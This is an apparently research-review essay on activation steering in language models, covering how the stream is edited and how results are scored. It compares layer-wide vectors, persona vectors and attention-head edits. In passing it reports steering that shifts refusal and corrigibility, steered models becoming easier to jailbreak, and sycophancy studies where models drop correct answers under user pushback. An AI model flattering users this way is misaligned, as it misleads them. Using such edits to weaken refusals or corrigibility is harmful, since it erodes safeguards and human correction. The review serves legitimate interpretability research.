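# Choosing the right granularity for intervening on model internals

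## What can be edited inside a language model, and how the result is scored

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further or by rewording the prompt. In steering, they instead edit some of the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. Researchers have used steering to change how often a model refuses requests, which language it answers in and what mood it writes in.

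Anyone who steers a model has to decide which part of the activations to change. That part is the intervention unit, and granularity is its size, from a whole layer with thousands of numbers down to a single number. Researchers disagree about which size is best, whether smaller edits do less damage, and whether a unit that people can interpret is also a better control. They also do not fully know why a method that works on one family of models does badly on another.

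### The residual stream and what writes to it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For every token, a transformer carries along a vector of a few thousand numbers called the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block (MLP for short). Each block takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for changing model internals, write a layer as two additions:

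x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

If we ignore the normalisation steps, which rescale the vector before each block uses it, the final vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added. An edit at one layer therefore stays in the residual stream for all later layers unless a later block cancels it by adding the opposite.

An attention block consists of several heads, which move information between tokens. Each head computes a weight for each earlier token, takes a weighted average of information from those tokens, and multiplies the average by an output matrix to get a vector as wide as the stream. The average is much narrower than the stream. In a model with 32 heads and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, each head works with 128 numbers. The head's output therefore always lies in one 128-dimensional subspace of the full space, called the range of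 the output matrix.

The hidden layer of the feed-forward block is made of MLP neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, back to the stream. Only the activation changes from token to token. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats heads and neurons alike because both add a term to the same stream.

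A coordinate is one entry of an activation vector. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" for any coordinate, including those of the residual stream. This is confusing because changing one coordinate of the stream changes the stream along one axis, while changing an MLP neuron usually changes many of the stream's coordinates. The neuron's fixed output vector has nonzero entries in nearly all of them.

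A single coordinate usually does not stand for a single concept. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has coordinates by representing them as nearly perpendicular directions. A space with d coordinates can hold at most d exactly perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. This works because any given text involves few of the concepts.

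The smallest case has three concepts in two coordinates, as arrows 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Raising the first coordinate by 1 moves the model one unit towards the first concept and half a unit away from each of the other two. The second coordinate responds to two concepts, with opposite signs. Researchers call such a coordinate polysemantic. In a real model, any two concepts overlap much less than in this example, but each concept has many more others to overlap with.

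### Adding a direction and removing one

The most common way to find a direction for steering is to subtract two averages. The researcher collects examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not, runs the model on both sets, records the activations x at some layer, and computes

v = (mean of x over examples with the behaviour) − (mean of x over examples without it).

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark of steering methods, computes the difference-in-means vector from 72 replies that express a concept and 72 that do not, then rescales it to length 1.

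To induce the behaviour, one adds the vector v at each token, scaled by the steering strength α, so x becomes x + αv. To suppress the behaviour, one can subtract the vector or project it out. Projecting it out removes the component of x along v, so x becomes x − (x · r)r, where r is v scaled to length 1.

Adding a fixed multiple of a direction r shifts every token's activation by the same amount, while removing r shifts each activation by an amount that depends on its component along r. If r = (1, 0, 0) and two tokens have activations (2, 1, 0) and (−1, 4, 2), adding 3r gives (5, 1, 0) and (2, 4, 2), so the first coordinate rises by 3 in both. Removing r gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 4, 2). The first coordinate falls by 2 for the first token and rises by 1 for the second, leaving both with no component along r.

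Researchers usually remove a direction from the whole network. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how models represent whether a statement is true, removes it at every layer and token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes a direction found at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projects it out at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise add it back. A few completions still showed the behaviour, which suggests that the direction accounted for most of the behaviour but not all of it.

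### Every unit ends as an added vector

Researchers also zero a component, multiply its activation, or replace it with its value on another input. All of these come down to the same thing, x becomes x + δ, and what differs is the set of vectors that δ can be. Tripling a neuron's activation from s to 3s adds 2s times the neuron's fixed vector. Zeroing it adds −s times that vector. Projection adds −(x · r)r. The intervention unit is a restriction on δ:

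| Intervention unit | What the added vector can be | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | any vector | all of them |
| Attention head | any vector in the range of the head's output matrix | for example, 128 of 4,096 |
| MLP neuron | a multiple of the neuron's fixed vector | 1 |
| Residual-stream coordinate | a multiple of one axis | 1 |
| Sparse-autoencoder (SAE) feature | a multiple of one direction from a learned dictionary | 1 |
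| Learned low-rank subspace | any mixture of a few chosen directions | a few, fixed in advance |

(A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns the dictionary from the model's activations without labels.)

A unit's size is a poor guide to its precision, as an invented example shows. Suppose the residual stream has three axes and the behaviour we want lies along axis 1. Movement along axes 2 and 3 is a side effect. We score each edit by dividing the length of its off-target part by its movement along axis 1.

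A difference-in-means vector for the whole layer is (1, 0.5, 0), perhaps because the examples with the behaviour were also more formal than the others. It causes 0.5 units of off-target movement per unit of target movement. The best available neuron writes along (0.8, 0, 0.6), so its ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The neuron is less precise than the layer-wide vector, even though it is a far smaller unit, a single number. An SAE feature with direction (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) is more precise than both. Its off-target part has length √(0.01 + 0.04) ≈ 0.22, so its ratio is about 0.25.

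Whether an edit to a head can work depends on the head's range, meaning the directions it can write to. Suppose one head can write only to axes 1 and 3. Restricting the layer vector (1, 0.5, 0) to that range removes the unwanted 0.5 and leaves (1, 0, 0), an edit with no side effects. Another head of the same size can write only to axes 2 and 3. Restricting the vector to its range leaves (0, 0.5, 0), which is entirely side effect, so this head can't reach the target at any strength.

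Extra dimensions can even make an edit cleaner. If an edit can combine the SAE direction with the neuron's vector, subtracting a third of the neuron's vector from the SAE direction gives roughly (0.63, 0.1, 0), with a ratio of about 0.16. This ratio is better than that of either vector alone because the subtraction cancels the movement along axis 3. A learned subspace can use this kind of cancellation if training produces it.

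The ranking would change with other numbers, so the example doesn't show which unit works best in practice. It does show that a smaller unit is not necessarily more precise. The example also leaves out the later layers, which respond non-linearly to the edited vector and may not respond at all to changes along some axes, so precision in a real model should be measured on the output.

### The usual score

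Most recent comparisons measure it with the score from *AxBench*. The researcher gives the steered model ordinary instructions, along with a concept that the steering should bring in. A second language model then judges each reply on three things, each with a mark of 0, 1 or 2: how well the reply expresses the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

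score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

and Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, spell out the rule that any zero makes the whole score zero.

Because the marks are whole numbers, a reply can get only five scores. Three 2s give 2, two 2s and a 1 give 1.5, one 2 and two 1s give 1.2, and three 1s give 1. Any mark of 0 makes the score 0. For example, a reply that is full of the concept, unrelated to the instruction and perfectly fluent has marks of 2, 0 and 2, so it scores 0 even though its ordinary average would be 1.33. An unsteered model that answers well but never mentions the concept also scores 0.

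Wu and colleagues report an average score of 0.239 for difference-in-means vectors across two sizes of Google's open Gemma-2 model. Since the lowest score above zero is 1, at least three quarters of the replies must have scored zero on at least one criterion. We can't tell which criterion from the average. An edit too weak to bring in the concept and one strong enough to wreck the sentence both score 0, though they are opposite failures for a question about collateral damage.

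The order of averaging also matters. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of the marks for each reply, then the ordinary mean over replies. Suppose one reply has marks 2, 0, 2 and another has 0, 2, 2. Each reply scores 0, so the method scores 0. Averaging each mark across the replies first would give 1, 1 and 2, and the method would score 1.2 although neither reply is acceptable. *Steerable by Design* (2026) avoids some of the ambiguity by reporting the concept mark separately and taking the harmonic mean of the other two marks for each reply to measure side effects.

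Studies also differ in how they choose the steering strength. Wu and colleagues try 14 settings for each concept, choose the best one on half of the test instructions and report the score on the other half. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) reports the maximum score across the strengths it tried, which somewhat overstates a method's performance. For some of their tests, Yang and colleagues fix one strength per method. They chose it on the evaluation prompts, which they acknowledge may slightly inflate the results.

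Papers also use different judges. Yang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to score concept expression, while *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with several possible values, uses the open model Qwen-3.6-27B. I would not read much into the difference between a score of 0.4 in one paper and 0.5 in another.

A larger gap is that the score reflects side effects only when they reduce fluency or relevance. A steered model that writes smoothly and stays on topic loses no points for becoming worse at arithmetic or easier to talk into harmful answers. Yang and colleagues built a suite of 15 measures partly for this reason, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

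### Four choices that studies tend to change together

When a paper reports that steering neurons works better than steering a layer, or the reverse, the two edits usually differ in more than granularity. An edit involves at least four choices besides its strength.

The site is the layer, and the point inside that layer, where the edit happens. Changing the site alone can change the results a lot. In *AxBench*, the score of difference-in-means vectors falls from 0.297 at layer 10 to 0.178 at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, and from 0.322 at layer 20 to 0.158 at layer 31 of the larger one. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) warns that a test at one fixed layer can make single-direction steering look unreliable even when a strong edit exists at another layer.

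An edit's effect also depends on its location within the layer. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) applied one method in two places while a model generated software tests. Editing the MLP output improved correctness at moderate strength. Edits inside the attention block, before its output matrix, could be stronger without making the text incoherent.

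The number of dimensions is how many independent directions the edit can use. People often confuse this with the site. A "whole-layer" edit can still be rank-1. For example, adding a difference-in-means vector to the residual stream moves activations along a single direction, just as an SAE feature does. Some concepts may need more than one dimension. Mueller and colleagues cite a finding that models represent the seven days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, so no single straight direction leads from each day to the next. *MAxBench* plots its score against the number of dimensions separately for each concept, which seems like the right approach.

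The basis is the set of directions an edit can use. A researcher can use the architecture's own axes, namely coordinates and neurons, or directions not aligned with them, which some procedure has to find. An edit to one residual coordinate and an edit along one SAE feature can have the same layer and number of dimensions and differ only in basis.

The last choice, and perhaps the one readers most often overlook, is how to estimate the direction. *AxBench* shows the effect of this choice unusually clearly because several of its methods use the same layers, concepts and additive edit, with one dimension each. Averaged over the four sites, a linear probe (a classifier trained to tell the two sets of activations apart) scores 0.098 when its weights serve as the steering direction. Difference-in-means scores 0.239. A direction that Wu and colleagues trained jointly to detect the concept and to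 produce text expressing it scores 0.543, more than five times the probe's score at the same granularity.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the type of edit fixed, varied which activations were used to build the vector, and found that results depended strongly on that choice. Estimates of the vector can also be unstable when there is little data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted directions on two separate halves of its examples. The two difference-in-means vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The two vectors from a regularised alternative had a similarity of 0.29, although that method separated held-out examples about equally well.

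*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tests probe directions, difference-in-means directions and directly optimised directions side by side, so that a failure caused by how a vector was built is not mistaken for a failure of additive steering. Comparisons of granularity need the same care. If a study compares a difference-in-means vector at layer 15 with neurons selected by a gradient score at layer 20, it has changed all four choices at once, and any of them could explain why one intervention did better.

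### What each kind of unit offers

The most systematic comparison of units is the survey by Mueller and colleagues, first released as a preprint in 2024. It focuses mainly on explaining models and covers steering as one application. It compares units on four criteria: sparsity (the unit involves little of the network), generality (it accounts for many inputs), selectivity (it affects only the phenomenon of interest) and faithfulness (it reflects what the model computes). Finer units tend to be sparser and more selective, while coarser units tend to be more general and easier to search. The three-axis example shows that a particular neuron can be an exception.

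A model has few layers, so even a slow method can test them all. However, everything passes through each layer, so replacing a layer's entire activations with those from another input makes the model give the output for that other input. This does not reveal where the behaviour is located. Knowing that a layer encodes a concept also does not reveal how to change that concept without changing anything else.

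Neurons and heads are built into the model, so an experimenter can test them one by one without training anything to find them. Neurons are fine-grained but usually polysemantic, and testing every set of them quickly becomes impractical because n neurons form 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets. Heads are far fewer and suit behaviours that depend on relations between tokens. But a head's output has many dimensions and almost always serves several functions, and when one head is disabled, others sometimes compensate. The effect of steering a few heads may therefore fade even if they were the right heads to edit.

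Directions that combine several coordinates, such as SAE features, are easier to interpret and more selective. But there are infinitely many of them, so a training procedure has to find them, and its results vary with the data and with chance. An SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly. Learned multidimensional subspaces can capture concepts that no single direction captures. Finding them typically requires a hypothesis about how the model does the task and pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. Training may also build the concept into the subspace when the model never represented it.

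Mueller and colleagues recommend different units for different purposes. They suggest using single directions found without labels to explain a behaviour from scratch, and learned subspaces to test a specific hypothesis. They think layers, heads or neurons may be enough for locating or editing a behaviour, since someone who only wants control doesn't need to understand the unit. They add that finer directions may be necessary for the best performance if the relevant concepts don't correspond to neurons or heads.

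In the 2024 preprint, Mueller and colleagues wrote that there was not yet much evidence on which units work best for particular applications. The published version points to two comparisons. In one, removing SAE directions reduced a model's bias much more effectively than removing neurons did. In the other, *AxBench*, directions estimated from labelled examples steered better than SAE features. SAE directions did worse in the second comparison, but there the alternative was another single direction at the same layer rather than neurons.

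## The case for editing a whole layer of the residual stream

Researchers who steer a whole layer usually add one vector to the residual stream at every token. Every head and every MLP neuron adds its output to the stream, so researchers can change a behaviour by editing the stream, without knowing which components produce that behaviour.

Difference-in-means vectors fit this structure well. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the vector for a layer equals the difference in the tokens' starting vectors plus the difference in what each earlier block wrote:

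v = v_start + v_block1 + v_block2 + …

If forty heads each contribute a little to a behaviour, v contains all forty contributions, and nobody has to find the heads first.

Editing a whole layer is also practical. Finding one direction per behaviour requires little computation, and supporters hold that a single direction is often sufficient.

### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023; often cited as Rimsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version that most later work builds on. The experiments used Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models and covered seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting changes to one's own goals).

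Each training example is a question with two answers, A and B. The researchers ran the model on each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. They subtracted the second residual-stream vector from the first at the position of the letter, then averaged these differences over hundreds of questions. To steer the model, they added a multiple of this average to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt.

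The layer was chosen by testing every layer, at strengths of +1 and −1, on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. Layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect in the smaller model, while layer 14 or 15 usually did in the larger one. In the larger model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had little effect, and adding it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60 instead of raising it.

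The vectors also changed free-text answers, even though they came from single letters. Computing one takes less than five minutes on a single GPU because it requires no training. Panickssery and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't require searching for individual attention heads, unlike an earlier method for making models more truthful.

They conclude that steering has little effect on general ability, but subtracting the hallucination vector removed almost half of the larger model's margin over guessing on a sample of general-knowledge questions. Each question had two options, so guessing would give the correct answer an average probability of 0.5. The model gave it 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with steering, and the 0.57 came from subtracting the hallucination vector.

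### Persona vectors

Contrastive activation addition needs a set of two-option questions for each behaviour. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues replaced these with a recipe that starts from a written description of a trait, and they called the results persona vectors. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, followed the recipe for 36 writing styles:

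1. A strong language model reads the description and writes pairs of opposing instructions, one asking for the trait and one asking the model to avoid it. It also writes ordinary questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee.
2. The model that the researchers want to steer answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers keep answers above 50 from the first group and below 50 from the second.
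4. They average the residual-stream activations over all the tokens of the kept answers in each group, and subtract one average from the other. This gives one vector per layer.
5. They choose a layer and a strength, and add the vector while the model writes.

Details vary between studies. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait, drops answers that score below 50 for coherence, and steers at the middle layer of each model.

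In Subbiah and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, formal tone, capital letters for emphasis and rhetorical questions worked well in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet worked badly. This makes some sense, since a vector added at every token suits a trait that shapes every sentence, and rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. Many vectors also had weaker effects when the model moved from the short questions in the recipe to writing summaries and emails.

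However, Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector only at layers 16 and 20. A supporter of whole-layer steering can reply that, for some of the traits where steering failed, an edit at another layer would have worked.

### Searching for the layer and the strength

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, John Robertson and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin argue that a useful rank-1 edit usually exists, and that the hard part is finding the right layer and strength.

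The experiments covered 20 concepts on three models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The concepts ranged from manners of writing, such as hedging and moralising, to topics, such as the sea and the Golden Gate Bridge. Following the persona-vectors recipe, each concept had 5 pairs of instructions and 100 questions, which gives 500 difference vectors per layer. A judge model rated replies to 100 other questions on a scale from 0 to 100, once for how much they showed the concept and once for coherence. The score was the average of the two ratings. A model that writes coherently but never shows the concept would score about 50, so a score of 55 is close to no steering.

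Their shortcut for choosing layers is a quantity they call prompt-boundary alignment. They record the difference vectors at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply, and scale each to length 1. The alignment of a layer is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

A = average of (vᵢ · vⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j.

A is 1 if all 500 differences point the same way and near 0 if they point in unrelated directions. Computing A requires no steering, and layers with high A were much more likely to allow a strong edit. Robertson and colleagues use the prompt-boundary vectors only to choose which layers to try. To steer the model, they add the vectors averaged over the reply, which worked better.

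The search covers every layer and nine strengths from 0.5 to 4.5. An 80-layer model has 720 combinations, far too many to try when each trial requires generating and judging 100 replies. Robertson and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that learns from earlier trials and limited it to 50 trials. They then ran it again with only the 15 best-aligned layers, which leaves 135 combinations.

On average, the unrestricted search needed 13.7 trials to reach 95% of its best score, and the restricted search needed 8.2. The best score changed by only 0.16 points on average. Based on the reported running times, the restricted search reaches a good setting a little under half an hour sooner. A full search of 50 trials takes about four hours, which is a fairer measure of the time a steering vector requires than the five minutes it takes to compute one.

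The shortcut noticeably lowered the best score for 8 of the 60 pairs of concept and model, by 10.8 points in the worst case. In one of the clearest failures, the Golden Gate Bridge on Gemma 2 2B, alignment at the prompt boundary peaked in early layers, but the best edits were at layers 24 and 25. The restricted search used layer 13 or 20 and scored 46 to 48, compared with 53 to 59 for the full search. Such failures mostly occur when alignment rises and falls at different layers for the prompt-boundary vectors than for the reply-averaged vectors, which researchers can check before steering. When the two disagree, Robertson and colleagues search the top 15 layers from both rankings, which cut the failures from 8 to 4.

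The results on Gemma 3 27B give good support to the larger claim that a useful edit usually exists. The best scores range from 74 to 93, and on 10 of the 20 concepts the best edit beats the average score from giving the model the five instructions. On the other two models, the search found no good edit for some concepts. The best edit for "evil" scored 55 on Gemma 2 2B and 60 on Llama 3.3 70B. All of these figures slightly overstate how well steering works, because the questions used for the final scores had also guided the search.

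How much the best layer varies between concepts depends on the model. Gemma 3 27B has about 60 layers, and in the published list of best settings, 16 of its 20 concepts peak between layers 28 and 34. A fixed layer near the middle would have been a decent guess. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the best layers fall between 24 and 45, and "professional" peaks at layer 5.

Other groups have reached similar views about layer choice. *TopoSteer* (2026) ranks layers from stored activations, again without steering trials. *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor to choose a layer for each input, on the view that the best layer for a given behaviour varies with the input. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steers a block of five adjacent layers because it found that the causal effect was spread across neighbouring layers.

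### Concepts whose direction changes with the input

Some concepts stayed difficult even with a good search. Robertson and colleagues explain this with a measure they call concept granularity, which describes how far the direction for a concept rotates from one question to another. It is unrelated to the size of the edit. Every edit in their study moves activations along one direction at one layer.

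To compute it, they take the average similarity γ between difference vectors that share a question but come from different pairs of instructions, and divide it by the alignment A, which covers all pairs:

G = γ / A.

They average G over the layers. Suppose the vectors for any one question have an average similarity of 0.6, but the average over all pairs is 0.5. Then G is 1.2, which means that the instructions agree fairly well about each question and the direction they agree on shifts between questions. Averaging everything gives a compromise that fits no question especially well. (G can also fall below 1, because vectors from different questions can share a pair of instructions, and vectors from the same question can't.)

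Across the 60 pairs of concept and model, granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best score (Pearson according to the abstract, Spearman according to the main text). Either way, granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Pooling the models may also exaggerate the correlation somewhat, because Gemma 3 27B tends to have lower granularity and higher scores than the other two, though most of the correlations within single models were also significant.

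The researchers also tried to solve the problem by building better vectors. Giving more weight to the more consistent instructions changed the score by 0.1 points on average, and dropping the least consistent pair lowered it by 0.7. They found that the question alone accounts for 42% of the variation in direction, and the particular combination of question and instructions accounts for another 42%. They conclude that no single vector can fully capture a concept like this, and suggest using vectors that depend on the context. This is a substantial concession, since the researchers support rank-1 steering.

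### An average carries every difference between the two sets

The main objection to difference-in-means vectors is that subtraction can't tell the behaviour apart from anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. Suppose that a share p of the examples with the behaviour are formal, a share q of the others are formal, and formality shifts the activations by f. If the shifts simply add up, then

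v = (shift due to the behaviour) + (p − q)f.

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the vector contains 0.4f, and steering with it makes the model more formal as well.

Panickssery and colleagues answer that their pairs cancel such differences, because both members of a pair contain the same question. This removes the question's topic and style, but the two members still have different answer letters. That difference cancels only if the answer showing the behaviour is A as often as it is B.

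*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where labels don't cancel. The models had to classify whether one statement contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradiction items, "contradiction" was a success and "entailment" a failure. A vector built from successes and failures should then mostly capture a preference between two words, and its effect could be mistaken for better reasoning.

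Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured the damage by deliberately skewing the topics in their examples. For ten concepts from *AxBench*, they built one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. Their vector was the average for one concept minus the average over all the concept classes, rather than a difference between two sets, but the algebra above applies to both. With the skewed examples, the vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Its cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849, so it had become mostly a topic vector.

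When the researchers removed the topic direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583, but this repair requires knowing what the unwanted difference is. Their own method, which doesn't require that knowledge, finds directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along them. It scored 0.543 on the skewed examples.

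Both repairs still add a single vector at a single layer, so the objection counts strongly against careless averaging but much less against intervening on the whole layer.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering that works well on average can still fail on individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) applied contrastive activation addition to 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each test question, they measured the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour, with and without steering. They built the vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they ended with the answer letter, included instructions, and included worked examples.

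Every kind of prompt gave vectors that worked on average, but these vectors shifted the model the wrong way on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the kind of prompt. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. These figures include shifts too small to change the model's answer, so they overstate how often a user would see the opposite of what they wanted, but they are still high for a method meant to control behaviour.

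For example, suppose three questions have difference vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0.5). Their average is (0.33, 0.17). Adding it moves the first two questions towards the behaviour but moves the third away, because the average's dot product with the third vector is −0.25.

Braun and colleagues could steer a behaviour better when its individual difference vectors agreed more closely with their average. The effects were larger, and fewer questions moved the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two answers formed well-separated clusters along the steering direction, and the clusters overlapped for the behaviours where steering worked worst.

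More data would probably not help much. Braun's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), found that for most of the 36 behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. Changing the kind of prompt also made little difference to which behaviours the vectors worked on, even though the seven kinds produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

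Braun and colleagues use nearly the same quantity as Robertson and colleagues. For a large number of unit vectors, the average similarity to the mean vector is the square root of the average similarity between pairs. Braun and colleagues hold the layer fixed and interpret low agreement as a sign that the behaviour has no coherent direction, whereas Robertson and colleagues compare layers and treat low agreement first as a reason to try another layer.

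Braun and colleagues tested 36 behaviours on one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, mostly at layer 13 and with a strength of 1. Robertson and colleagues criticise this kind of fixed setting, but layer 13 was a reasonable choice because Panickssery and colleagues had found the largest effects there for all seven of their behaviours in the same model. A search over layers would probably help some of the 36 behaviours. It seems unlikely to fix those where half the questions move the wrong way, because their difference vectors point in different directions, and any single direction will improve results on some questions while worsening them on others.

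### Where to read the activations

Researchers also have to decide which text the model reads and which token's activations go into the average. *Where Steering Signals Come From*, by Jiaran Ye and colleagues, compares these choices on 20 targets and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The targets include mentioning a particular thing, writing in a style, refusing and talking nonsense. For each choice, the researchers searched the same range of layers and strengths and kept the best success rate, meaning the share of replies that were readable and showed the target:

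| Text that the model reads | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Steering vectors work best when they are extracted from activations that include no answer, and worst when they are extracted from the answer alone, even though the answer is full of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues infer that a good steering vector captures the state of a model that is about to do something, while activations from a finished answer mostly reflect what the model has already done.

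They tested this with 16 tasks in which the two states are easy to separate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Once the model has written "small" as the opposite of "big", it has nothing left to work out. Vectors from just before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that included it. The two states are harder to separate for styles, because a model halfway through an emoji-filled answer is still preparing more emojis. That would explain why averages over the instruction, question and answer do fairly well.

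This account also suggests a cleaner subtraction. Ye and colleagues take the last activation of a prompt that sets up the behaviour and stops just before it. They then subtract the last activation of a second prompt, which has the same final question and half-written answer but lacks the instruction and examples that called for the behaviour. This raised the success rate over ordinary contrastive averages from 0.601 to 0.863 on Gemma 2 9B, from 0.584 to 0.725 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.348 to 0.546 on Llama 3.1-8B. The edit is still a single vector added to the stream.

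Their ranking appears to contradict Robertson and colleagues, who found that averages over the reply steer better than the last prompt token, but the two studies tested slightly different things. Persona vectors average over the answer's tokens with the instruction still in context, and none of the six sources in the table does exactly this. The closest source averages over the instruction, question and answer, so it also includes the prompt's tokens. It beat the last prompt token on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.527 to 0.506, so the best place to read the vector may depend on the model.

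## The case for editing a few attention heads

A layer's difference-in-means vector includes a contribution from every earlier head. Supporters of head-level steering think most of these contributions have little to do with the behaviour, so keeping only the few that matter should give an edit with fewer side effects.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between tokens. If a reply depends on something earlier in the conversation, such as an instruction to be funny or a complaint from the user, that information has to pass through heads. Heads are also few enough to test one by one. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of them (32 in each of 32 layers), compared with about 350,000 MLP neurons. For some behaviours, only a handful of heads seem to matter much.

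### Inference-time intervention

This approach began with Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, who tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to attract common misconceptions, with 5,918 answers labelled true or false. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on each question and answer, and record every head's output at the last token.
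2. For each head, train a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, and measure its accuracy on examples it has not seen.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
4. While the model writes, shift the output x of each kept head along that head's own direction θ, so x becomes x + ασθ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. Scaling the shift by σ lets the same strength α work for heads whose activations vary by different amounts.

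Many probes on individual heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. A probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4%, so the best head held nearly all the information that a linear probe could use. Li and colleagues chose to edit 48 heads, with an intervention strength of 15.

"Inference-Time Intervention" used probes to choose which heads to edit, but the probe weights were not the best directions for steering. The paper's main score multiplies the share of answers that are truthful by the share that are informative, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". The unedited model scored 30.5%. Shifting the heads along the probe weights raised this to 34.8%, and shifting them along difference-in-means vectors raised it to 42.3%.

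Head steering raised the score most on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in the prompt improved the original LLaMA more than head steering did. Its score rose from 30.5% to 49.5% with prompting, to 43.5% with head steering, and to 51.4% with both.

Li and colleagues also found that shifting selected whole heads scored higher than shifting either a larger or a smaller unit, with each method at its own best strength. The selected heads scored 42.3%, against 35.4% for all the heads and 39.2% for the same number of coordinates chosen one by one. The scattered coordinates made more answers truthful than the selected heads did (55.3% against 45.1%), but they made the answers less informative and moved the model's next-word probabilities about seven times as far from normal.

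The shift is the same at every token, so editing any number of heads in a layer adds one constant vector to the residual stream between the attention block and the MLP. Adding that vector directly would give the same result. Choosing heads is therefore a way to build a better layer-wide vector, which affects what the comparisons below can show.

### Sycophancy at three sites

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of heads with other sites. In its test, a model answers a TruthfulQA question, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. A judge model marks both answers. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that the model replaces with wrong ones.

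Genadi and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the individual heads, then steered against the direction given by each probe's weights. The signal was easy to detect outside the heads too. In Gemma-3-4B, the best probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% and the best on an MLP output reached 97.3%. But only the heads gave useful control:

| Edit | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
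|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random directions in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, MLP output | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe directions, selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

In Llama, editing the heads along the probe directions removed 26.7 points, and editing them along random directions removed 9. Part of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the heads in almost any way.

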